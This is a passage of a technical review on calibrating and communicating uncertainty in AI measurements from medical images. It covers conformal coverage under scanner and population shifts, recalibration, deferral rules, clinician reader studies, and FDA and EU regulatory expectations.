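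Many studies still test coverage only on people from the same dataset. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Brain Age Predictions via Conformal Prediction* (Samanta, Shafiei and colleagues, 2026) reports a median coverage of 91% over 100 random splits of scans from people aged 6 to 22. Random splitting makes the calibration and test groups alike, so good coverage mainly confirms that the method works as designed.

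### Coverage by sex, age, ethnicity and disease

Differences between groups of patients can cause the same problem within one hospital. Piçarra and Glocker (2023), in *Analysing race and sex bias in brain age prediction*, trained a network on 1,215 brain scans and tested it on 42,786 from the UK Biobank study. The errors differed significantly between men and women, between Black and White participants, and between Black and Asian participants. The study did not measure uncertainty, but if one group's errors have a standard deviation 20% larger than the value used to set constant-width 90% intervals, those intervals will have about 83% coverage in that group.

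In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025) measured coverage by group. They used data from 2,200 people in two studies to predict how the volumes of two brain structures would change over several years. A prediction counted as covered only if all of a person's later measurements fell inside the band. With one calibration for everybody, coverage was below 90% in several groups, including people with mild cognitive impairment, Asian participants, and people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Calibrating each group separately raised the average coverage to 90%.

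However, the smallest groups are hard to judge. Each split had about 400 calibration cases and 220 test cases, so a group that made up 2% of the sample would have about eight people for calibration and four for testing. A finite 90% interval requires at least nine people for calibration.

In *Quantifying uncertainty in brain-predicted age using scalar-on-image quantile regression*, the 90% intervals for brain age contained the actual age of slightly under 90% of healthy people, but only about two in three people with cognitive impairment. An actual age below the interval means that the brain looked older than the person was, and this was about five times as common in people with cognitive impairment as in healthy people.

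Researchers use brain age to detect brains that look unusually old, so many of these misses may be what they are looking for. The misses would be a serious failure if the purpose were to estimate a patient's age. A miss rate of one in three among sicker patients would also be a serious failure for a measurement such as ejection fraction.

Testing many groups will also turn up some low coverage figures by chance. If true coverage is 90% everywhere and a hospital tests 20 groups of 50 patients each, the lowest result will typically be about 82%. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of Alzheimer's forecasts, sensibly specifies which groups to check before examining their coverage. It specifies one each for sex, age, race, education, genetic risk and several measures of severity, such as people aged 80 or over for age and people with at most 12 years of schooling for education.

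### How many local cases does recalibration need?

The most dependable remedy is to recalibrate on patients from the hospital where the model will be used. The conformal guarantee then applies again, even if the training data came from elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues tested moving the two ends of their reference intervals separately. With 40 local scans, this cut the median share of healthy people outside the 95% intervals from 54% to 4.2%. Fitting new intervals from scratch on the same 40 scans left 10.4% outside. They consider about 40 scans adequate for 90% intervals, 80 for 95% and 120 for 99%.

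These numbers are reasonable minimums, but larger samples would be safer. With 40 scans, the most extreme scan on each side sets that end of a 95% interval, so one odd case can change it a lot. Across 1,000 random choices of the 40 scans, the share of cases outside the interval ranged from 2.2% to 6.5% in the middle half of the results. For 99% intervals with a separate guarantee at each end, the formula requires at least 199 cases, so 120 are too few for the full guarantee. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the intervals were right within each age group or sex.

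A hospital with very few scans may do better with a method that makes more assumptions. When data from 22 sites were available, a statistical model with an adjustable term for each site needed 20 local scans to reduce the share outside the 99% intervals to 1.3%. With the same number of scans, the conformal correction left 8.1% outside.

Scaling the predicted standard deviations also needs fewer cases if the errors are Gaussian. For the bone-age model with the new X-ray machine, the correct factor is 2. With 50 local X-rays, the estimated factor has a standard error of about 10%, so coverage would probably be between 81% and 95%, which is imprecise but much better than the 59% without scaling.

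A radiologist would have to read those 50 local X-rays to provide reference values. If the errors have doubled, the intervals must be twice as wide to reflect them, and the hospital may decide that the model is no longer useful.

### Reweighting the old cases

Weighted conformal prediction tries to avoid the need for local reference values. It keeps the old calibration cases but gives more weight to those that resemble the new hospital's patients. The weight of an image x is

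w(x) = how common such images are at the new hospital ÷ how common they were at the old one.

The method then sets the interval width to the weighted 90th percentile of the scores, with a small allowance for the new case.

In the earlier example, half of the old scans were poor, compared with 80% at the new hospital. Each poor scan therefore gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and each clear one gets 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. To calculate these weights, the new hospital only has to know what share of its own scans are poor. With the weights applied, the constant-width interval grows from ±10.3 to ±12.3 points, which restores 90% coverage.

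*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of brain-network imaging, recommends this method for differences between scanners, which seems too optimistic. The weights correct for a different mix of images, but they work only if a given image leads to the same errors at both hospitals. If the new scanner's images are unlike any in the old set, reweighting the old cases can't correct for the difference.

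Large weights also reduce the effective number of calibration cases, which is roughly (Σw)² ÷ Σw². With 399 old cases, it is about 293 in the example above. If only 5% of the old scans had been poor, it would be about 31, because some 20 scans would carry most of the weight. Estimating weights is harder for whole images than for two known categories. *KMM-CP* (2026) develops a way to estimate them for molecules. In its tests of ordinary conformal prediction on one dataset, coverage differed from the target by an average of 0.4 percentage points without a shift and 18 with one.

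When the new mix of patients is unknown, a hospital can use the interval width required for the worst group. In the example, ±13.2 points would give at least 90% coverage for any mix of clear and poor scans, but the intervals would be wider than necessary for the clear ones. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found the same problem in image classification, where the worst-case method reached the target coverage in all 100 test settings but greatly exceeded it.

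### Can software spot the images it will get wrong?

Half of Gustafsson's methods withheld estimates for images that looked unfamiliar or had a high predicted variance. The most successful version fitted a statistical model to the features of the training images and withheld an estimate if a new image matched the model worse than 95% of the calibration images did. It should therefore withhold about 5% of estimates on data without a shift. These are the results for the Gaussian network.

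| Images | Estimates withheld | Coverage on all images | Coverage on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cells, unfamiliar cell counts | 46% | 54% | 89% |
| Brain tumours | 3% | 87% | 88% |
| Skin lesions | 15% | 80% | 82% |
| Heart ultrasound | 29% | 73% | 75% |
| Stained tissue | 9% | 59% | 60% |

The method worked almost perfectly on synthetic images but hardly worked on real ones. In the heart test, it withheld nearly a third of the estimates, but the intervals for the rest were barely more reliable. An image can be unusual in ways that don't affect the measurement, and the network can still get an ordinary-looking image wrong.

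*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports a better result. Withholding the most uncertain predictions made the others more reliable, including on shifted images. But that study classified images as normal or abnormal and did not test prediction intervals. Laves and colleagues found that calibrated uncertainty helps to detect altered images, but this also provides little evidence about whether the intervals for the remaining images are right.

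Such a detector may be more useful as an alarm for the hospital than as a filter for individual patients. If it normally withholds 5% of estimates and suddenly withholds 29%, the hospital can tell without any reference values that something has changed. The size of the increase is a poor guide to how badly coverage suffers, though. The tissue images had the lowest coverage of the medical datasets, but the detector withheld only 9% of their estimates.

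Kompa and colleagues suggest watching the average interval width for the same purpose. This can work only if the method widens its intervals on unfamiliar images. Methods with constant-width intervals cannot do this, and the polymer model did not.

### Checking coverage while the model is in use

The direct way to monitor coverage is to count how often later reference values fall outside the intervals. Published tests of this in medical imaging are hard to find, so the figures here are calculations rather than clinical results.

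A hospital can detect a large drop in coverage with few cases. Suppose it checks 20 cases and investigates if six or more fall outside their 90% intervals. If coverage is still 90%, it will investigate unnecessarily about 1% of the time. If coverage has fallen to 59%, it will detect the drop about 89% of the time. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% with reasonable reliability would take about 250 cases.

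Reference values often arrive late. If a patient has a confirming MRI three months after an ultrasound, the count reflects the scanner and software in use three months earlier. A hospital can shorten the delay by having an expert read a small random sample of images every week. The expert should not see the model's estimate first, because the estimate could influence the reading and make coverage look better than it is.

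It is also misleading to count only the cases that happen to get a reference value, since doctors are more likely to order a second test when a scan is poor or a result looks odd. Suppose a model measures 1,000 patients and the hospital checks all 100 with high uncertainty but only a random 90 of the other 900. The intervals cover 80 of the 100 and 85 of the 90. The raw coverage is 165 out of 190, or 87%. But each of the 90 stands for ten patients, so the better estimate is

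(80 + 10 × 85) ÷ 1,000 = 93%.

This correction works only if the hospital knows how likely each patient was to be checked. If doctors choose cases by instinct, the hospital has to guess those probabilities.

The review of brain-network imaging also recommends adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. It adjusts the intervals after every reference value. For a target of 10% misses, the update is

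new a = old a + γ × (0.10 − miss),

where a is the miss rate used to set the next interval, γ controls the speed, and "miss" is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it didn't. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers a by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The changes balance when one interval in ten misses.

The method can be used without knowing what caused the shift, but it adjusts only as fast as reference values arrive. If doctors send mainly difficult cases for a second test, it will tune the intervals to those cases and make them too wide for everyone else. Even with prompt and complete reference values, it controls only the average coverage over time, not the coverage in each patient group.

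## Do clinicians decide better when they see the uncertainty?

A predicted standard deviation helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Gheiji and colleagues expect an uncertain prediction to prompt a second read, more imaging or a confirmatory test. Few studies have tested whether clinicians respond this way, and most of those were about diagnoses rather than measurements.

### Four ways to display it

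The table shows four possible displays for the earlier patient with an estimated ejection fraction of 42% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

| Display | What the cardiologist sees | What the model must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 42% (31% to 53%) | Coverage, for patients like this one |
| Chance of crossing a threshold | 10% chance of being below 35% | The bias and the shape of the errors near 35% |
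| Coloured warning | 42%, in amber | The order of the cases, and also the scale if the cut-off is in points |
| No output | "Repeat the scan" | The same as for a warning |

Clinicians can easily misread an interval as meaning that every value in it is equally likely. A cardiologist who did so would put the chance of a value below 35% at about 17% instead of 10%. The 95% conformal guarantee also holds only on average over many patients, but a reader may think it applies to this patient in particular.

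The threshold probability saves the cardiologist this arithmetic but is more sensitive to bias. If the model's estimates are 4 points too high, its 95% intervals still contain about 89% of the true values, but the real chance that the ejection fraction is below 35% is 29%, nearly three times the displayed figure. A hurried reader might also mistake the displayed figure for the chance that the patient needs a defibrillator, which also depends on symptoms and other factors.

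A colour-coded warning is quick to read, but a number without a warning can still be wrong. Even with a correct standard deviation of 3 points, the error exceeds 6 points in about one case in 20. Withholding the estimate prevents anyone from using a bad number, but the clinician may not know whether the image was poor, the anatomy was unusual or the software had failed. Withholding some estimates may also encourage people to trust every number that appears.

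Clinicians' preferences conflict slightly. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports interviews about alerts for deteriorating patients, in which six participants wanted to know how certain or biased a prediction might be, and five wanted clear graphics with very little text.

Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, showed cardiac critical care clinicians three sketched designs: a plain cloud of error, one that used shape to highlight low uncertainty, and one that used colour to highlight high uncertainty. The clinicians' trust seemed to depend less on the amount of uncertainty than on whether the display made its sources clear. A clinician who knows that part of the heart wall is hidden has a reason to repeat the scan, but "±10 points" alone gives no indication of what to do. Current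 methods are poor at separating the sources of uncertainty.

### The evidence on measurements is thin

No published reader study seems to have compared the same continuous measurement with and without its uncertainty. The closest studies each lack part of that comparison.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. Their mean absolute error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days when they saw a model's estimate. Adding an explanation, which showed similar parts of training images, lowered the error to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not statistically significant. With the explanations, some participants' errors fell by up to 7.1 days and others' rose by up to 4.6 days. The time per image did not change significantly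 (17 seconds without explanations and 20 with them).

The study measures reliance in a way that suits continuous estimates. The "weight of advice" is

(first estimate − second estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate).

If a sonographer first estimates 150 days, sees a model estimate of 170 and changes to 163, the weight given to the model is 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65, which was also the average in the study. The model's error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better on average by copying its estimate every time. But sonographers normally date a pregnancy by measuring the fetus, and none of the participants had training in judging fetal age by eye.

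Nicolson and colleagues also count over-reliance, defined as moving towards the model's estimate when it was worse than the participant's first one. A good decision can therefore count as a mistake. Suppose the participant's first estimate is 10 days too low and the model's is 12 days too high. Moving halfway to the model's estimate leaves an error of 1 day, but it counts as over-reliance. By these definitions, about 66% of responses to the model's estimates were appropriate.

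Better information about which estimates to trust might have raised that share, but the study did not display the model's uncertainty. The model chose each estimate from a set of two-week categories, such as 18 to 20 weeks. These ranges were not prediction intervals, since nearly all had about the same width however hard the image was.

In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to choose the radiotherapy dose for the rest of a patient's treatment, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. Graphs showed the model's uncertainty about the recommendation and about the predicted outcomes. Nine clinicians each assessed eight lung cancer patients, and eight clinicians each assessed nine liver cancer patients.

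The clinicians changed 75 of their 144 decisions after seeing the AI's advice, mostly moving toward it. Two of the lung clinicians changed none of theirs, and one of them wrote that trials had shown no benefit from higher doses. Agreement between clinicians rose, with the intraclass correlation for a single clinician going from about 0.1 to 0.2 for both cancers. But the recommendation always came with its uncertainty, so the study cannot separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. There was also no known correct dose, so the closer agreement does not show that the clinicians decided better.

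One of the lung clinicians' concerns was that the error bars on the predicted outcomes were small. This concern is sensible because predicted variances are often too small.

Outlining a lesion is closer to measurement than diagnosis is. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of AI-drawn outlines, some with the uncertainty shown and some without. When they saw the uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. They also rated the outlines slightly higher, at 3.7 instead of 3.4. These results suggest that showing the uncertainty doesn't slow physicians down, but they don't show that the physicians found more mistakes. The reviews could have been faster because the physicians checked the right places or because they checked less.

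### Diagnoses and predictions of risk

The evidence on classification is more extensive but also mixed. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested radiologists on suspicious breast lesions. A heatmap of the areas that influenced the model did not improve their accuracy, but a heatmap combined with the model's certainty improved it by 2.8% (95% confidence interval 1.5% to 4.0%). The p-value of 0.045 suggests weaker evidence than this interval does. The radiologists' willingness to change a diagnosis depended most on how certain the AI was.

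The largest of these studies used patient records rather than images. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model*, asked 20 emergency physicians to predict which patients had bacteria in their blood. Each reviewed 100 cases, first without and then with the AI's risk estimate and its 95% interval. They classed a prediction as uncertain if its interval included 5%, the threshold for concern.

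The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well predictions separate patients with a condition from those without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

| Cases | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.639 | 0.703 | 0.770 |
| AI certain | 0.649 | 0.710 | 0.794 |
| AI uncertain | 0.567 | 0.593 | 0.616 |

The gain was statistically significant overall and where the AI was certain, but not where it was uncertain. This pattern could have appeared even if the physicians had ignored the interval, because the AI could help less in the uncertain cases. Those cases also mostly had predicted risks near 5%, which makes them harder to separate. Choi and colleagues had no group that saw the risk without its interval, so their study can't establish whether physicians used the interval to decide when to follow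 the AI.

Physicians can also see the uncertainty and still accept a wrong answer. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells, shown with uncertainty scores. They agreed with 12 of 30 wrong predictions. Some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which gave the experts a reason to accept the mistake. With so few responses, the real rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%, and the study again had no comparison without the scores.

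Several studies find that uncertainty information raises trust. Physicians in Choi and colleagues' study rated their agreement that the intervals made the model more trustworthy at an average of 4.1 out of 5. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* cites earlier work in which people who saw a model's uncertainty were more likely to follow its predictions.

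More trust is a benefit only if the uncertainty is right. In the earlier example of an understated standard deviation, the interval would run from 36% to 48%, and a cardiologist who saw it might wrongly rule out a value below 35%. The same cardiologist might have been more careful with the estimate alone. A badly calibrated interval could therefore do more harm than none, though the studies described here do not measure how often this happens.

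### When the software refuses to answer

Deferral means deciding in advance how much uncertainty is too much to trust an estimate. When the uncertainty exceeds that threshold, the software passes the case to a human or requests another scan. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that models should be able to abstain in this way.

BoneXpert, a bone-age program that more than 200 hospitals were using by 2022, has a rule for withholding a bone age. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule. The program estimates a separate bone age from each of 21 bones. It drops a bone if its appearance is abnormal or if its age is too far from the average of the others (more than 2.4 years in children with a bone age above 7). If fewer than eight bones remain, it gives no bone age. Disagreement between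 the bones resembles the spread in an ensemble, though it is not a learned variance.

The program rejected 59 of the 14,036 X-rays in the RSNA collection (0.4%) because too few bones remained. In clinical use, it would also reject 80 X-rays that image processing had made too sharp and four X-rays of nearly mature hands in which it could not use the radius, a forearm bone, bringing the total to 143 (1.0%). According to the paper, hospitals can avoid most of the extra rejections by changing how they process and position the images.

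The maker chose the threshold of eight bones as a compromise between safety and efficiency. Martin and colleagues write that any value from 5 to 11 would have merit. Another 29 X-rays had 8 to 10 usable bones, so a threshold of 11 would have raised these rejections from 59 to 88, still only 0.6%. Extra caution may add more rejections in other systems, and a threshold fixed by the maker is the same for a hospital with ten radiologists as for a clinic with none.

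To look for errors among accepted images, the researchers compared the program's values with the original reader's on 8,250 X-rays from Tübingen, Germany. The two differed by more than 1.8 years on 121 X-rays, which three experts then reread without seeing either value. The program's value was more than 1.5 years from the experts' average in 6 cases, and the original reader's was in 72.

This is good evidence that large errors were rare, with some qualifications. The Tübingen X-rays were also part of the training data, although cross-validation gave nearly the same average error. The search could not find errors that the program and the reader shared. One of the paper's authors works at the company Visiana, and the three experts were also authors.

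The comparison does not show how much the rejections contributed. At a rejection rate of 0.4%, the program would have rejected about 35 of the Tübingen images. The rule could then have prevented many more large errors than the six that remained, but it could also have rejected images the program would have measured well. We would need the program's estimates for the rejected images to tell.

Deferral is especially important here because users rarely correct the program. In a survey that Martin and colleagues cite, 83% still looked at the X-ray, mainly for signs of disease, but 40% never changed the bone age and another 43% changed it in fewer than 5% of cases. The automatic check also covers only some risks. *A comprehensive validation study of the latest version of BoneXpert* warns that children with mild to moderate skeletal dysplasia, a disorder of bone growth, could be missed, because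 a person reading the X-ray would normally also assess the bones' structure.

### Waiting for a better image

Sometimes the software can defer just by continuing the scan. In *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence*, Benson, Walton and colleagues (2025) describe a model that gives no fetal age until it is sufficiently certain. It predicts an age and a standard deviation for one video frame per second, ignores frames with a standard deviation above about 10%, and combines the rest. If q is the standard deviation so far and σ that of the new frame, the new frame gets the weight

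K = q² ÷ (q² + σ²).

(The paper has the running estimate where q should be.) The starting guess is 140 days, with a standard deviation of about 35%. After one frame with a σ of 10%, the combined standard deviation falls to about 10%. A second frame lowers it to about 8%.

In 99 test videos, the median wait was 24 seconds, and more than 95% of estimates arrived within a minute. The mean absolute error was 3.7 days for pregnancies of 14 to 27 weeks. The videos were made from shuffled pieces of routine scans, so they don't show how long a novice would wait.

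The formula assumes that frames have independent errors. If every frame shows the same misleading view, the standard deviation falls but the estimate doesn't improve. This is partly why the model samples only one frame per second. Stopping at the first confident estimate could also favour overconfident ones, as may have happened with the knee scans in CUTE-MRI.

### Does the human do better on the cases passed on?

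Studies of deferral often report only the accuracy on the cases the software keeps. *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making* explains why: the human's accuracy is unknown, so the method assumes the human is always correct.

*Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* reports a simulation in which a model classified 92.4% of lesions correctly. When it referred the most uncertain 20% to a dermatologist, its accuracy on the rest was 98.2%. Per 100 lesions, the model makes 7.6 errors without referral and 1.4 on the 80 it keeps, so it would have misclassified 6.2 of the 20 it referred. Total errors would fall from 7.6 to 5.4 if the dermatologist misclassified 4 of those 20, but rise to 8.4 if the dermatologist misclassified 7. The model's accuracy on the lesions it keeps would be the same in both cases.

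For measurements, the same reasoning implies that a single reader should replace the model only if the reader's error is likely to be smaller. Suppose the model's standard deviation for an X-ray is 6 months and the reader's is 8, about the figure Martin and colleagues give for readers of the RSNA images. Replacing the model's estimate with the reader's would make it less accurate. But if their errors are independent, an average weighted by the inverse of each variance has a standard deviation of 4.8 months. It may be wiser to combine the two readings than to discard the model's, unless the model cannot handle the image at all.

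Deferral can also miss most failures. In *Temporal Uncertainty Localization to Enable Human-in-the-loop Analysis*, software referred the 10% most uncertain outlines on cardiac MRI to an expert for correction. The share of images with failed outlines fell from 16.2% to 11.3%, while random referral brought no significant improvement. If the expert corrected every failure referred, about half of the referred images had failed outlines, three times the overall rate, but about 70% of all failures were never referred.

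The workload depends on the method as well as the threshold. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, trained models to decide which chest X-rays to defer to a radiologist. For fluid around the lungs, using uncertainty cut the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36% at the same accuracy score.

A hospital can refer every case whose standard deviation exceeds a set limit, or it can refer a fixed share of cases. After a change of scanner, a set limit can produce more referrals than staff can handle if the model gives the new images higher standard deviations. Referring a fixed share keeps the workload steady, but more bad estimates may go unreviewed when the model has become less reliable.

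### Which patients get deferred?

A single uncertainty threshold can affect groups of patients differently. If one clinic has old ultrasound machines, the software may defer 30% of its patients but only 5% of those at a better-equipped clinic. Deferred patients may wait longer for an answer or benefit from more expert attention. The problem is more serious when the software makes large errors for a group without predicting high uncertainty, because it then keeps the bad estimates.

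Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, tested this with a continuous output. They used brain MRI scans to predict the ADAS-13 and MMSE, two clinical scores for assessing Alzheimer's disease. They then removed the most uncertain predictions and compared the root mean squared error of the rest between patients under 70 and those aged 70 or over.

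With ordinary training, the gap in error between younger and older patients narrowed for the MMSE as more of the uncertain cases were removed, but not for the ADAS-13. Training on equal numbers of younger and older patients made the initial gap slightly smaller but increased the error in both groups, and the gap then widened for both scores as uncertain cases were removed. A method that gives more weight in training to the group with the larger error did best, with smaller errors and a narrowing gap. The balanced training set had only 326 patients, 163 in each group, compared with 603 in the full set, so having less data may partly explain its poor result.

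These tests compare the errors in the cases kept, but not how often each group is deferred. In a set of healthy children from Los Angeles, BoneXpert's root mean squared error was 0.75 years for African-American girls and 0.55 years overall. Its published rejection rates are for the RSNA images as a whole, so they don't show whether the program also rejects more X-rays from the group it measures least accurately.

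*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks do not test fairness, deferral and workload together. A hospital that adopts a deferral rule would therefore have to record for itself, in each patient group, how many cases the software defers to clinicians and how large its errors are on the rest.

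## What do regulators ask makers to show about uncertainty?

Before a company can sell measurement software for medical images, it usually has to give a regulator evidence that the software is accurate. So far, the US and European rules mostly concern the software's typical error. Regulators could also require a tested uncertainty estimate for each patient's measurement.

In June 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its guidance on quantitative imaging. It covers radiological devices that measure something on a scale where differences between values are meaningful, such as a tumour's volume. It does not cover ranked categories, such as the BI-RADS scores for suspicious breast lesions. The guidance is not binding. The word "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach that meets the legal requirements.

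FDA defines uncertainty as a non-negative number that describes the spread of values one could attribute to the measured quantity. This definition includes standard deviation but not bias. A model that overestimated every ejection fraction by exactly 8 points could have almost no uncertainty in this sense, so FDA lists bias as a separate item to test.

The agency recommends that manufacturers include uncertainty in the performance specifications of every quantitative imaging function, in the unit of the measurement where possible. They should cover the whole operating range and state the conditions under which they obtained the figures. For ejection fraction, that means showing the uncertainty at 25% as well as at 60%. This is sensible because the two models that Kabra and colleagues tested made their largest errors below 40%.

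FDA also warns that tests under controlled conditions will probably show less uncertainty than clinical use. One example is a test on a phantom, an object that stands in for the patient. A phantom avoids reader error because its true size is known, but it is simpler than a patient.

The recommended assessment has ten steps. The manufacturer defines the measurement and its conditions of use, chooses a reference standard and suitable metrics, and characterises the device's performance under the conditions on its label. It decides whether a patient or a lesion counts as one case, which statistics to calculate, what results would be acceptable, and how to design and analyse the study. Then it collects the data, analyses them and compares the results with the acceptance criteria.

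The order of these steps matters because the results of Wibbeke and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer who chose the uncertainty measure afterwards would rarely have to report a failure.

The FDA expects more evidence for fully automated tools than for those whose output a user reviews and corrects. A user who checks an outline of the heart will usually notice a large error, but perhaps not a small bias. For a fully automated tool, the manufacturer should test the software on clinical images that include difficult cases, and phantoms alone are unlikely to be enough. The manufacturer should also help users understand when the software will make errors that are hard to recognise. A good predictive variance would flag the individual images where this happens, which a manual can describe only in general terms.

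### Would the same figure for every patient be enough?

FDA prefers that manufacturers display uncertainty on screen whenever possible, but it does not explicitly ask them to calculate it from the patient's own image. A manufacturer could apparently follow the guidance by showing the device's limits of agreement next to every result.

Covering the whole operating range would require a little more. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 7 points for ejection fractions below 40% and 4 points for higher ones. The software could then display a margin of about ±14 points for low estimates and ±8 for the others. Two patients with an estimate of 42% would still get the same margin, even if one had a clear scan and the other a poor one.

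The software would also have to choose the error range using its own estimate, so a patient whose true value was 34% but whose estimate was 41% would get the more reassuring ±8.

A typical error across patients would probably satisfy the FDA guidance. Its examples of suitable statistics, limits of agreement and the total deviation index, describe groups of patients. If a manufacturer cannot provide a specific uncertainty metric, FDA recommends information on the main sources of variability instead. The guidance can also be read more strictly, as asking for the uncertainty of each scan's measurement. FDA wants uncertainty information to help users interpret results, and the sources of error it lists include image noise, artefacts and the patient's position, which differ from one scan to the next.

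By the same guidance, a manufacturer that does display an uncertainty for an individual result should have to show that it is correct. FDA recommends supporting any performance claim with studies whose acceptance criteria are set in advance, and "±6 points" next to a patient's result is such a claim. The ten steps do not mention calibration of the predicted uncertainty, though, so the manufacturer has to choose the test.

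### The 2025 draft on AI devices

FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers AI in all kinds of medical devices. It refers makers of devices that take measurements from images to the 2022 guidance and adds recommendations on testing, labelling and monitoring.

The draft treats the uncertainty of a device's outputs mainly as information that helps FDA's reviewers interpret those outputs. Where no other rule specifies what to do, it suggests that repeatability and reproducibility studies can help quantify this uncertainty. FDA notes that these studies do not compare the device with a reference standard, so they can quantify only part of the uncertainty.

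The suggested summaries of precision are the standard deviation for a patient and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the measurement. The same standard deviation gives a larger coefficient when the measurement is smaller. For ejection fraction, a standard deviation of 3 percentage points is a coefficient of 5% at an ejection fraction of 60% and 10% at 30%. FDA does not expect a precision study in every case, for example when repeated tests would expose patients to too much radiation.

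The draft mentions calibration analysis for devices that predict a patient's prognosis and calibration plots for continuous risk scores, but both check predicted risks rather than predicted variances. For AI models in general, it calls for "an explanation of any calibration of the model output". A manufacturer could answer this by describing how it rescaled the variances, without showing that the rescaled variances matched the errors on new patients. The methods FDA mentions for continuous outputs assess the estimate rather than the predicted variance. They are mean absolute error, root mean squared error, scatter plots, Bland-Altman analysis and Deming regression, which fits a line while allowing for errors in both measurements.

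The draft comes closest to addressing individual uncertainty in its recommendations for a device's public summary, where FDA recommends describing the statistical confidence of predictions and any other metrics of uncertainty, "as applicable". The worked example doesn't clarify what this means for a measurement, because its imaginary device classifies patients as having or not having a heart condition. The example gives confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity, which describe uncertainty about the device's average performance.

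Several other recommendations would make a test of uncertainty more realistic. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and FDA suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Manufacturers should break down the results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment. They need enough patients for a statistically powerful test of a subgroup only if they make a specific claim about it.

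The draft also warns against treating repeated observations of one patient as independent. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, ten from each of 100 patients, and the errors on any two images of the same patient have a correlation of 0.8. For estimating the average error, the effective number of images is

1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 122.

A confidence interval that ignored the correlation would be almost three times too narrow. This is a risk with echocardiogram frames and MRI slices, where many images can come from a few people.

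### When software discards the difficult scans

FDA gives an example of two devices that use the same diagnostic model and reject poor images before analysing them. The device that rejects more images may look more accurate simply because it has removed more of the hard cases from its test. It may also leave more patients than necessary without a result.

The remedy is to report how many cases the software rejected and to recalculate its performance as if it had failed on all of them. For example, suppose a device rejects 15% of echocardiograms and its prediction intervals contain the reference value for 90% of the rest. In the worst case, coverage over all patients would be

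0.85 × 90% = 76.5%.

A second device that rejects 2% and has 88% coverage on the rest would score at least 86%. The first device may still be the better choice if the rejected patients can easily have another scan. But a buyer who saw only 90% and 88% would not know about this trade-off. The same calculation works for deferral based on predicted variance.

### Clinicians, monitoring and the status of the draft

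FDA distinguishes between testing software alone and testing the "human-device team". For AI that helps clinicians make decisions from images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares clinicians with and without the device. Such a study could add a third group that sees the estimate without its uncertainty. Published research on measurements still seems to lack this comparison. The draft does not ask for a third group, but it warns that explanations and visualisations can seriously mislead users if the manufacturer hasn't tested them, and this is surely also true of a displayed interval.

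The draft also recommends planning how to detect changes in performance after a device goes on sale, whether from new patients or from changes in the input data or users' behaviour. But FDA generally does not require such a plan for devices that reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It can require monitoring for new types of device or for those that need full premarket approval.

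In the FDA's worked example, each hospital first tries the software for a month on some of its patients. The software then recalculates its performance every six months and emails the hospital and the manufacturer if the result is out of range. A measurement device would need a supply of new reference values to do the same.

FDA had not finalised the draft by October 2026. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the draft on the B-list, for documents that FDA would publish as resources permitted. But *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, and that FDA was taking comments on those priorities until the end of November.

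McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reported that two large trade associations considered the draft at least partly redundant. Their objection has some merit for measurement uncertainty, because the 2022 guidance is more specific about what to report. However, the draft gives more detailed advice on rejected images and repeated observations, which would be worth keeping.

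### Europe and the reporting guidelines

In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation requires devices with a measuring function to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their intended purpose. The manufacturer must also state the limits of accuracy, and a fixed range for the whole device would seem to meet that requirement. These rules are law, unlike FDA's guidance, but they are less detailed.

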